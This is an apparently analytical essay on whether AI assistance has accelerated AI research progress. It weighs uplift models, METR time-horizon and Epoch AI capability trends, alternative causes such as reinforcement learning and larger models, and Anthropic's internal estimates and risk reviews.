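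Suppose that uplift jumps to 4x overnight and stays there, and that staff and computing power keep growing as before. Research effort is then s = 2.14 times what it would have been. If research speed at first rises in proportion to effort, as Greenblatt's formula assumes, then after t years research is faster than on the old trend by a factor of

s / [s − (s − 1) × 3^(−t)]

This factor is 2.14 on the first day, 1.22 after a year and 1.06 after two. The researchers are still four times as fast as they would be without AI, but each improvement now takes more work. The table compares this jump with an uplift that starts at 1x and doubles every six months.

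| Time since the start | Doubling time after a single jump to 4x | Doubling time if uplift doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 4.0 months | 7.0 months (uplift 1x) |
| 6 months | 5.4 months | 5.7 months (uplift 2x) |
| 12 months | 6.1 months | 5.2 months (uplift 4x) |
| 24 months | 6.7 months | 4.8 months (uplift 16x) |

After 12 months, uplift is 4x in both cases, but the trend is steeper in the one where uplift has been rising. In the long run, the slope depends on how fast uplift grows, while the level of uplift only determines how far the trend sits above the old one. A single, permanent jump to 4x would eventually make time horizons about 1.7 times as long as on the old trend, which is less than the factor of two by which METR thinks it can misjudge any one model.

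Keeping the doubling time at four months would require uplift to grow almost tenfold a year, from 4x to about 40x after 12 months. Cotra makes the same point about Anthropic. Hiring and growth in computing power used to offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, but they can't support a faster pace unless they speed up too, so AI has to make up a growing shortfall. Cotra therefore estimates that after several months of faster progress, Anthropic would need an uplift of around 10x to keep progressing at double the old pace, though this is very uncertain.

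Forecasts that combine all research inputs can exaggerate how much AI progress will speed up. Kwa calculates that tripling compute each year raises research input by about 1.6 times a year. If compute grew eightfold over two years while uplift reached 3.5x, research input would be 5.1 times as large. But compute has already been growing at about that rate, so its share of the increase, a factor of about 2.5, would mostly keep progress on its old trend. Only the remaining factor of 2, which comes from uplift, would push progress above that trend.

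### Can the speedup sustain itself?

Uplift could keep rising if better models speed up research enough to produce still better models. Cunningham and colleagues call this acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up even without growth in staff or computing power. They calculate how strong the feedback would have to be for that to happen.

In Epoch AI's data, a 1% increase in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. With a return to research of 1, that increase leads to another 1% increase only if the 0.065 points raise research effort by 1%, or about 15% per full point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

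The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. If uplift has since risen to 4x, it has grown by about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think 4x is very likely an overestimate. The 4x figure also measures how much faster people work, and research as a whole speeds up less. Under Greenblatt's formula, a 4x uplift makes research 2.14 times as fast, which is about 5% per point, or a third of the way to the threshold.

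These are averages over more than a year, and the gain per point is probably rising. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Feedback below the threshold can still steepen the trend. At 9% per point, a 1% improvement in algorithms eventually leads to about 0.6% more, which leads to about 0.36% more, and so on, for a total of about 2.5%. Above the threshold, each round would be larger than the one before. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar threshold with a "reproduction number", which is above 1 when gains grow from one development cycle to the next and below 1 when they shrink. Progress can be fast while the number is below 1, for instance because training runs are getting larger. The number can also pass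 1 before anyone sees a speedup, so we can't tell which side of the threshold a company is on from the slope of a capability trend alone.

An acceleration could also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts because AI helps with some parts of building a model more than others. Suppose that training involves two processes, each using half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the compute needed for that process, training would be only twice as efficient, and further progress would depend on the other process. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

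*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps someone pick apples but takes only the low-hanging ones. Results from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, are consistent with this comparison. Agents found speedups cheaply at first, but their progress had nearly stopped by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors' labor cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup, and their returns fell much more slowly. Better agents may find harder speedups, so the plateau may not apply to models newer than those METR tested.

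In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham list several reasons why an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data, experiment compute and training compute. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also call the paper's calibration very loose and a first draft.

### From faster research to a released model

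Even a large speedup in research takes time to show up in the published trend. Researchers have to find an improvement, test it at a small scale and include it in a training run. Then the company has to finish training, test the model and release it. Better pretraining methods may not be usable until the next full training run, but improvements to later stages of training can go into an update of an existing model.

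Companies shorten the delay by using their models before they release them. Kwa assumes that Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview in the first quarter of 2026, before the company announced it in April. Releases have also become frequent. Todd points out that Claude Opus 4.6 came out less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos Preview followed about two months later. But companies can develop several generations at once, so each model may take much longer than two or three months to build.

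If the delay is four months and uplift doubles every six months, staff uplift on the day of a release is about 1.6 times the uplift reflected in that release. For example, when staff have a 4x uplift, the chart shows the effects of about 2.5x.

The delay also affects how to interpret a model that is above the trend. In the Mythos system card, Anthropic argued that if AI help had caused a change in slope, the help would have come from earlier models, not from Mythos. Greenblatt thinks this gets the implication backward, because if weaker models had already caused a large speedup, Mythos should cause an even larger one, which would appear in later releases.

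### The size and date of the bend

The table shows what each of these views predicts for the time horizon chart, starting from a seven-month doubling time and assuming a four-month delay. In every row except the last, uplift reaches its stated level in March 2026, the month of Anthropic's staff poll, so the first affected models come out in July. In the last row, uplift starts at 1x in July 2025 and doubles every six months, reaching 4x a year later. The right-hand column gives the date when time horizons would be twice as long as on the old trend.

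| View | Predicted doubling time | Twice the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| Labor can't replace compute at all | stays at 7 months | never |
| Uplift of 1.55x, with no diminishing returns | 5.9 months from July 2026 | autumn 2029 |
| Uplift of 2x, with no diminishing returns | 5.3 months from July 2026 | spring 2028 |
| Uplift of 4x, with no diminishing returns | 4.0 months from July 2026 | spring 2027 |
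| Single jump to 4x, as ideas get harder to find | 4.0 months in July 2026, 6.1 months a year later | never |
| Uplift doubling every six months, as ideas get harder to find | 5.7 months in May 2026, 5.2 months in November 2026 | autumn 2027 |

A different delay would move the dates by a few months, and the rows without diminishing returns probably overstate how long the steeper slope would last. Even so, AI help would not have put time horizons a full doubling above the old trend by the end of 2026 under any of these views. The slope could change sooner, but it doesn't double in any row. For AI help alone to make models released in late 2026 improve twice as fast, the uplift in Greenblatt's formula would have to be at least 5.3x by the middle of the year, higher than Anthropic's staff reported in March.

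## Have public measures of AI capability sped up?

METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index are both rising faster than in the early 2020s. Most of the speedup dates from 2024, which is too early for AI help to explain much of it. If coding agents were speeding up research enough to matter, there should be a second speedup from late 2025 onward, but the public data don't clearly show one.

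### METR's doubling times

METR has estimated the trend in time horizons on three sets of tasks. Using the original set, Kwa and colleagues reported in March 2025 that time horizons were doubling about every seven months. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and retested 14 models. In November it added much longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best public models had by then reached time horizons of 27 hours.

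| Published | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026 | whole series from 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days (interval 107 to 161) | 7-fold |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | new, harder tasks | about 110 days | 10-fold |

The January revision did not change the long-run trend but made recent growth look faster. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered the time horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. This made the recent trend line about a quarter steeper, even though the models were the same. METR thinks the added tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. For comparison, Greenblatt's estimate of a 1.55x researcher uplift would make the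 line 18% steeper.

The horizons of individual models show that growth sped up after about May 2024. On the January tasks, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024, an increase of about 40% in fourteen months. It then grew 12-fold in nine months, reaching an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. From there it doubled about every 3.7 months, reaching 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

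On the old tasks, the speed-up appeared later and was smaller. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) calculated in August 2025 that horizons had doubled every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days so far in 2025, compared with every 210 days historically. Someone with only those figures might have dated the speed-up to 2025, when AI help is a more plausible cause than it would be earlier.

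### Epoch AI's test for a break

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) sets out a more careful way to look for acceleration than judging a chart by eye, since a few points near the end can suggest almost any curve. It covers four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning problems.

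For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a definite date. It fitted each curve to only the earliest AI models and checked how well the curve predicted later ones, then added one more model and repeated the process. The main score was the average size of the error over the six months after the cutoff, which penalizes flexible curves that fit the old data closely but predict new data poorly. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, partly because frequent releases can look like fast progress, and its main conclusions held in all four.

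A single straight line fit three of the measures poorly. Across those three, two separate lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024. The line for reasoning models starts higher and climbs two to three times as fast. Every model that advanced the frontier of the ECI after October 2024 was a reasoning model, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

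WeirdML V2 was the exception, as a single straight line fitted its scores best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't trained their models for such conditions. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the analysis might have missed an acceleration.

Splitting models by type doesn't date the break precisely. Epoch AI had earlier put the start of the faster ECI trend in early 2024, some months before o1-preview. The test also couldn't rule out a gradual acceleration, because on individual measures several upward-curving lines predicted almost as well as the pair of straight lines. None of the eight curves had two separate bends, so if progress had sped up again in late 2025, one of the smooth curves would probably have started to predict better than the straight lines. But in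 April, few models from that period were available to test this.

### Could the bend come from the tests?

Lewis argues that three measures agreeing on 2024 may be weaker evidence than it seems, because all three may have the same flaw. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared around the same time as reasoning models, which do best at those tasks. The newer benchmarks also separate models more sharply, with slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as those from before 2024. Adding them would tilt a combined index toward the new models' strengths, so the index could accelerate even if ability grew at a constant rate.

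METR's original suite similarly combines two kinds of task. The shortest are single actions, while the longer ones consist of many such steps. Raising an agent's success rate on each step from 95% to 98% raises its chance of finishing a 20-step job from 36% to 67%. Steady improvement therefore looks slow on the short tasks and fast on the long ones. Lewis finds that the trend steepens at about the point where models had mastered the short tasks.

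Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a related problem by re-estimating how difficult METR's 228 tasks are for AI, without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models crossed that range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same period in which the horizon jumped.

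Some of the 2024 jump is therefore probably an artifact. But the flat stretch ends at 30 minutes, and horizons have kept doubling far faster than every seven months since then, so the flat stretch can't account for the whole change. Lewis's explanation is harder to dismiss, because a test of longer jobs would keep the line steeper for as long as models were progressing through those jobs. WeirdML V2's trend stayed straight, but this doesn't settle the matter, because Epoch AI attributes it to training while Lewis attributes it to a single benchmark having no mixture of tests to shift. Lewis calls the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive.

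Better tasks would not remove Lewis's more general objection that no AI measure has equal units of ability. Time horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If each minute were an equal unit of ability, that increase would be larger than all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it is 1.3 doublings. Both scales put the models in the same order, and we can't determine from the scores which one spaces them correctly.

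Even so, we can check whether the trend changed at a time when AI help should have changed it.

### Why 2024 is too early

Companies built the models of 2024 with the tools of 2023 and early 2024, mainly chatbots and programs that suggested the next few lines of code. Anthropic released its preview of Claude Code in February 2025, the same month as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the jump from 5 minutes to an hour was over by then. In early 2025, AI was still slowing down the developers in METR's first trial.

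The size of the speedup makes AI help an even less likely cause. Shortening the doubling time from 196 days to 131 makes progress 1.5 times as fast, which under Greenblatt's formula requires a researcher uplift of about 2.8x. Epoch AI's two- to threefold increase in slope would require an uplift of between 5x and more than 12x. Anthropic's own staff recalled a gain of only 20% from AI in August 2024.

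A speedup that began in 2024 therefore needs some other explanation, such as the spread of reinforcement learning. It also changes the baseline for judging how much AI has helped. Comparing the latest doubling time of 3.6 months with the original seven months makes progress look 1.9 times as fast, but most of that gain came before coding agents were useful.

### Is there a second bend?

The uplift researchers at the AI companies get from AI seems to have grown mostly since late 2025, so AI help should start to steepen the trend line again from then. The table shows how different speedups would change the faster trend, using both of METR's January estimates because they give quite different baselines.

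| Overall progress speedup | Starting from 131 days | Starting from 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 months | 2.9 months |
| 1.18 times (uplift of 1.55x) | 3.6 months | 2.5 months |
| 1.76 times (uplift of 4x) | 2.4 months | 1.7 months |
| 2 times | 2.2 months | 1.5 months |

The 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues reported is consistent with a small speedup on the 131-day trend. It is also within that trend's confidence interval, so it could equally mean no change. Compared with the 89-day trend, it would be a slowdown. Neither column supports a doubling of the pace. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed in between, and a single slope fitted to several years of models would understate any change that began in 2026.

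Another check is a forecast from January 2026, when Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Continuing the old seven-month trend would have given a little under 20. After Claude Opus 4.6 came out at about 12 hours, Cotra (2026) wrote in March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, that the forecast was much too conservative. But the 27 hours that METR measured in November is close to the original forecast. The new tasks may be harder for their length than the old ones, which would lower the measurement, but a large second acceleration should still have carried public models well past 27 hours. If the doubling time had fallen from 3.6 months to 1.8 in January, horizons by November would have been about seven times as long as the 3.6-month trend implied.

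The other public index gives a similar result. In spring 2026 Todd reported outside estimates that put Claude Mythos Preview roughly on Epoch AI's existing trend, with a score of about 161 that was probably slightly too high. Those estimates were converted from Anthropic's own scores, so they were not independent tests. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarizes a METR note of December 5, which gives a possible reason why OpenAI's data on pretraining loss break from their trend while the ECI and MCI, an index from METR's November update, do not.

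Some people see a step in the trend line rather than a bend. After a step, the line continues at its old slope from a higher level, as it might if one company did an unusually large training run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was always skeptical of this reading but accepts that public models alone are consistent with a step at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress.

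*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) predicted a slowdown. It replaced METR's exponential with two S-curves, one for the abilities of base models and one for the gains from reasoning. In its forecast, the gains from reasoning would grow fastest in June 2026, and the forecast would fall visibly below METR's from about July. METR's November results don't show that slowdown, but they cover only a few months in which it could have appeared.

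So far, public measures of AI capability fit a constant, faster rate of progress since 2024 better than they fit a second acceleration. But a further speedup of 10% or 20% could still have occurred.

### The missing months

The time horizon was least reliable just when a second bend should have begun. METR's January suite had only 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of them and estimated the lengths of the other 26. Once a model completes nearly every task, its horizon depends on a few failures among the longest ones, so one or two different results can change it a lot. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the November rate.

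In May, METR added Mythos Preview, whose time horizon exceeded the 16 hours that the suite could measure reliably. At that point, METR had published no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Reliable measurements resumed only with the harder tasks in November, so public data provide little information about the month-to-month pace between May and November.

Uncertainty about human working times affects the trend's slope less than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with allowances for failed human attempts, small samples and guessed times. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the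 times for those tasks would be too short, recent models' horizons would be too low, and the true trend would be steeper than the published one.

### Work that is hard to check, and models nobody outside can test

The three measures that sped up in Epoch AI's test consist largely of programming and mathematics. A computer can check the answers in both, which makes it easy to train models on them and test the results. Progress may have been slower on other kinds of work, which make up much of AI research.

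METR's November update included some tasks that are hard to score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models have been improving on hard-to-score tasks, but there is no long public series to show whether that improvement has sped up.

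Figures from inside the companies suggest how wide the gap may be. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) converted ECI scores into time horizons at an 80% success rate and compared them with those OpenAI and Google report for their own research work. The converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would lower the whole line by the same number of doublings without changing its slope. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. That comparison covers only four months, and the two horizons measure different kinds of work.

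METR's public chart could hide a speedup because it includes only models that outsiders can use, while companies do their research with newer ones. A constant delay between internal use and release would move the trend line to the right without changing its slope, but a growing delay would flatten it. If a company held its models back for two months at the start of a year and four months at the end, the public would see only ten months of its progress in that year, and a real speedup of 20% would not show on the chart. The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic comes from data that include unreleased models.

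## What besides AI help could explain faster progress?

AI capabilities began improving faster in 2024, before AI could have helped researchers much, so something else must have contributed. The main possible causes are a new kind of training, more computing power used for each answer, larger budgets, and training aimed at the skills that benchmarks test. These explanations differ on when and where progress should speed up.

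### Reinforcement learning

Progress could have sped up because companies did more reinforcement learning, a stage of training that comes after pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a program checks its answers, and training makes the approaches that worked more likely. If this caused the speedup, progress should have accelerated from 2024 onward, mostly in work that a program can check, which matches Epoch AI's results. But Epoch AI cautions that within the same few months, models also began to write out their reasoning and used more computing power per answer. The trend data can't separate the effects of these changes.

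Reinforcement learning may speed up progress only temporarily. Suppose a company starts by using 1% as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, then increases the amount for reinforcement learning 100-fold a year and the amount for pretraining fourfold. The two amounts are equal after about 17 months. From then on, computing power for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the company's total supply of chips, and progress should return to roughly its earlier rate.

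Companies would keep their gains even if the faster growth proved temporary. *METR Time Horizons* considers a scenario in which the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 was an aberration and the seven-month doubling time has fully returned by 2027. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months would still leave time horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been. Companies would be about two years ahead without having increased their computing costs any faster than before.

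In that scenario, progress should have begun to slow in 2026, but METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months shows no slowdown. Reinforcement learning may still have had room to grow, or another cause, possibly AI help, may have taken over as its effect faded. If the doubling time would otherwise have returned to seven months, a straight trend line would hide an overall speedup of about 1.9x.

Reinforcement learning might explain a speedup that people usually credit to coding agents. In a November 2026 post in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist looked at each company's ECI scores separately. OpenAI's models produced the 2024 bend, while Anthropic's trend didn't change until late 2025, when its slope roughly doubled. Since each company has sped up once, nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speedup may be the same one OpenAI had earlier.

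Training models to reason at length is a serious alternative explanation, but it fits the time-horizon data less well than the ECI data. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already reason at length in February 2025, and its one-hour time horizon was part of the first rapid rise. For this explanation to work, Anthropic would need to have adopted the technique early but scaled it up late. In that case, Anthropic's trend should stay straight at its new slope and then flatten, whereas increasingly useful AI help should keep making it steeper.

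### More computing power for each answer

A model can often do better by working longer on a problem, for instance by checking its answer or trying several approaches. This takes computing power, which researchers call inference compute. A company can spread the cost of training over all its users, but it pays for inference with every task.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the cost of the best performance on METR's tasks has plausibly been growing exponentially. If the length and cost of agents' tasks both triple each year, AI's cost relative to human labor stays the same. If cost grows faster than length, AI becomes less competitive, and higher spending stops being a source of progress once AI costs more than hiring a person. Ord also suggests that reinforcement learning is approaching its limits and only inference scaling remains. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching any fixed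 level of ability falls fast.

In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Greenblatt argues that a rising cost per task doesn't by itself show that extra spending caused the progress. Suppose a person charges $100 an hour and last year's model did one-hour tasks for $3 each. If this year's model does four-hour tasks for $12 each, it still costs 3% of what the person would charge, and each task costs more only because it is longer. If the model needs $100 for each four-hour task, its cost has risen to 25% of what the person would charge, so at least part of the gain came from spending more.

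Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was like the $12 case. A likely exception was the work behind the gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which used much more computing power relative to human cost. Greenblatt's charts use invented data for illustration, but the number of tokens (pieces of text) that models used in METR's tests supports the suspicion. When models succeeded on tasks near their time horizon, they typically cost about 3% as much as a person, and this percentage didn't rise from one model to the next. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons since 2024 doubled about every three months. The prices are estimates, and models may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks, but neither problem would easily hide a steep rise in relative cost.

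Extra spending could also add only a limited amount. Greenblatt supposes, as an illustration for easily checked tasks, that eight times as much inference compute doubles the time horizon. Raising spending from 3% of human cost to 100% would then add about 1.7 doublings, or six months of progress at METR's November rate. That is enough for a visible jump, but too little to explain two years of fast growth.

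### Larger training runs, more staff and more money

Larger training runs should improve models on many kinds of task, including those that a program can't check. But growth in computing power was already part of the old trend, so it can explain faster progress only if that growth has sped up. Training compute had been growing four- to fivefold a year. To double the overall pace of progress on its own, it would have to grow about 400-fold a year if it supplies a third of progress, or about 90-fold if it supplies half. No company can add chips that quickly for long. Lorica reports that METR, which saw Anthropic's internal figures, is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speedup there.

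Spending has accelerated, most of all at Anthropic. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. More revenue pays for more chips, so a speedup that appears first at Anthropic could come from its revenue growth as well as its coding agents. But each dollar also bought less computing power, because the price of renting AI chips, which usually falls by about 30% a year, had just risen by 30% in four months.

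Extra money can also pay for experiments, which METR's finding about training compute doesn't cover. Tadepalli argues that a company should buy experiment compute in proportion to its researchers' uplift from AI. If it does, then under Greenblatt's formula, 55% of the gain in research speed (on a logarithmic scale) comes directly from AI help and 45% from the extra chips. But the company would have had less reason to buy those chips without AI, so whether they count as a separate cause is partly a matter of definition.

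Hiring is the least promising explanation. Cotra says that Anthropic's human workforce has kept growing at about the same rate as before, and doubts that any amount of hiring could have doubled the company's pace.

### Training aimed at the tests

Companies know which skills popular benchmarks measure and can build practice problems similar to the ones on those benchmarks. Scores on them then rise faster than general ability. If this explains the speedup, it should be largest on well-known types of test and small or absent on unusual ones. The unchanged trend on WeirdML V2 fits this explanation.

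Such training often improves real skills as well as scores. A model that has practiced thousands of programming problems is better at programming, which is also the skill that helps AI researchers most. But progress on programming tests doesn't show progress in everything. Todd's favorite check is revenue, because companies are unlikely to pay more for a model that is better only on benchmarks. Judging by revenue, the gains seem useful to customers, though sales also depend on products and prices.

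Tuning models to benchmarks can also distort comparisons between companies. METR estimated that Anthropic's rate of progress had nearly doubled, but the estimate fell to 1.4x when METR included other developers' models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

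### The Mythos Preview jump

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. On AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, Mythos Preview scored about 161 and Opus 4.6 about 153. At the old rate of nearly 16 points a year, an eight-point gain would have taken six months.

Some analysts used the slopes in Anthropic's system card to estimate more than eight months of progress in two months. Anthropic had fitted two straight lines that met at a chosen model. When they met at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.9. When they met at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3, and two months at 4.3 times the old pace is 8.6 months of progress. But the steeper line after Opus 4.6 depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview. The next system card put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a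 year, or about five months early. The evidence therefore supports six or seven months of progress in two months better than eight.

Most of that could have come from a larger model. Todd notes that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was about five times as large. If Anthropic also used five times as much computing power to train it, that would equal about 13 months of normal growth in training compute. Assuming that compute supplies between a third and half of progress, and that algorithms improved by two months at their ordinary pace, the expected gain is between 5.5 and 7.5 months. However, the price is only indirect evidence of the training run's size. Greenblatt guessed that the run used about 10^27 calculations, which is roughly on the industry's long-term trend, so it may have been unusually large only by Anthropic's standards.

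Claude Opus 4.7's score supports this explanation, because a larger size would have helped only Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 scored only about one point above the old AECI trend, and Anthropic published its system card nine days after the one for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff presumably had similar AI tools while building both models. If those tools had tripled the pace of research, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too, unless Anthropic left its newest methods out of that model.

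Anthropic may also have tuned its models to the internal tests that make up part of AECI. The converted estimate of about 161 on Epoch AI's public index can't rule this out, but later models are a better check. The table compares Epoch AI's scores for the best model at each date with a straight line through GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 Pro. The line rises by about 15 points a year.

| Model | Date | ECI score | Straight line |
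|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 158.6 |
| Mythos Preview (converted estimate) | April 2026 | about 161 | 159.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.5 |

Two months later, Claude Fable 5, a public Anthropic model, scored slightly above the Mythos estimate, so that estimate was probably not badly inflated. But a score of 161 was only about one point above the industry's trend line, or less than a month ahead. OpenAI and Google DeepMind set every record on this index from August 2025 through May 2026. Mythos Preview looks like a large jump mainly when compared with Anthropic's earlier models, which had been behind. That fits Todd's suggestion that Anthropic was catching up.

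Another explanation Todd considers is that models may have begun to learn general skills, such as planning and correcting errors, that carry over from tasks lasting weeks to tasks lasting months. If so, progress on agentic tests would keep accelerating. One reader objected that being able to finish a feature in a few weeks doesn't make a junior programmer ready to lead a project of a million lines of code.

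The other explanation is AI help, but by Greenblatt's estimate of researcher uplift, it would turn two months of progress into only about 2.4 months. Anthropic also interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and concluded that AI had not contributed significantly to those advances. It called this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate in public, though it gave outside reviewers more detail. Anthropic had a reason to prefer this conclusion, because an AI-driven doubling of its pace would have crossed a threshold in its safety policy. Even so, the conclusion is consistent with the arithmetic and with Opus 4.7's score.

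The most likely explanation for the jump is therefore a larger model and some catching up. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's unreleased models show continued faster progress, which one increase in size can't explain. Either Anthropic kept making its models larger at an accelerating rate, or something else caused the later progress.

### Telling AI help apart from the rest

If AI help is speeding up progress, the speedup should grow as the tools improve, after a delay of several months for training and release. Anthropic's staff were probably using Mythos Preview in early 2026, so its effect on research should appear mainly in models from the summer onward. Epoch AI's scores through June are too early to show much of it. A single increase in model size would instead produce a one-time jump in scores, while reinforcement learning would produce a steeper slope that eventually flattens.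 The most informative result would be several increases in slope, each following a better internal model.

If AI assistance is causing the speedup, it should also appear first at the companies with the best internal tools, because developers that wait for public releases get the same help months later. Anthropic's late-2025 speedup fits this prediction, but Anthropic also had the fastest revenue growth and may have scaled up reinforcement learning late, either of which could contribute to the speedup. A better test would compare research areas within one company. Anthropic already rates how much of each kind of research task Claude does, so it could check whether progress has sped up most in the areas where Claude's share has grown most. The result could still mislead, because AI may take over the easiest areas first, and those might have improved quickly anyway.

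Finally, some of the speedup should remain after subtracting the effects of computing power and staff. Outsiders will find this comparison the hardest to make, because companies rarely publish how they divide their chips between training, experiments and customers. Alongside its index of AI-led research, Anthropic proposed regular public measurements of how AI companies allocate compute, and published a first snapshot of its own allocation. Regular figures would show whether experiment compute began growing faster before or after staff started using better agents. Extra chips would be a more plausible independent cause if the faster growth came first, since a company may have bought later chips because AI had given its researchers more to test.

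## How much faster is Anthropic progressing, and how much of it is due to AI?

Measuring how much of the faster progress is due to AI requires data that AI companies rarely publish, such as how they divide their chips and how good their unreleased models are. METR spent the late summer and autumn of 2026 studying such data at Anthropic. Until then, the main estimates of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress came from the company itself, and they rose steeply during the year.

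### Anthropic's own estimates

The lowest estimate is from Amodei, who in February 2026 estimated the total speedup from coding models at 15% to 20%. He thought it had been 5% six months earlier, too little to notice, and that AI was only just becoming one of several factors that mattered.

Anthropic argued in its February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Outsiders could not see much of the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal tests of research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey.

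In May, METR found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of evidence from after the model's release. METR's own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. METR also asked Anthropic for measures that would give earlier warning. Partial help can also speed up research, so even a sound case for low risk would have been little evidence about the pace of progress.

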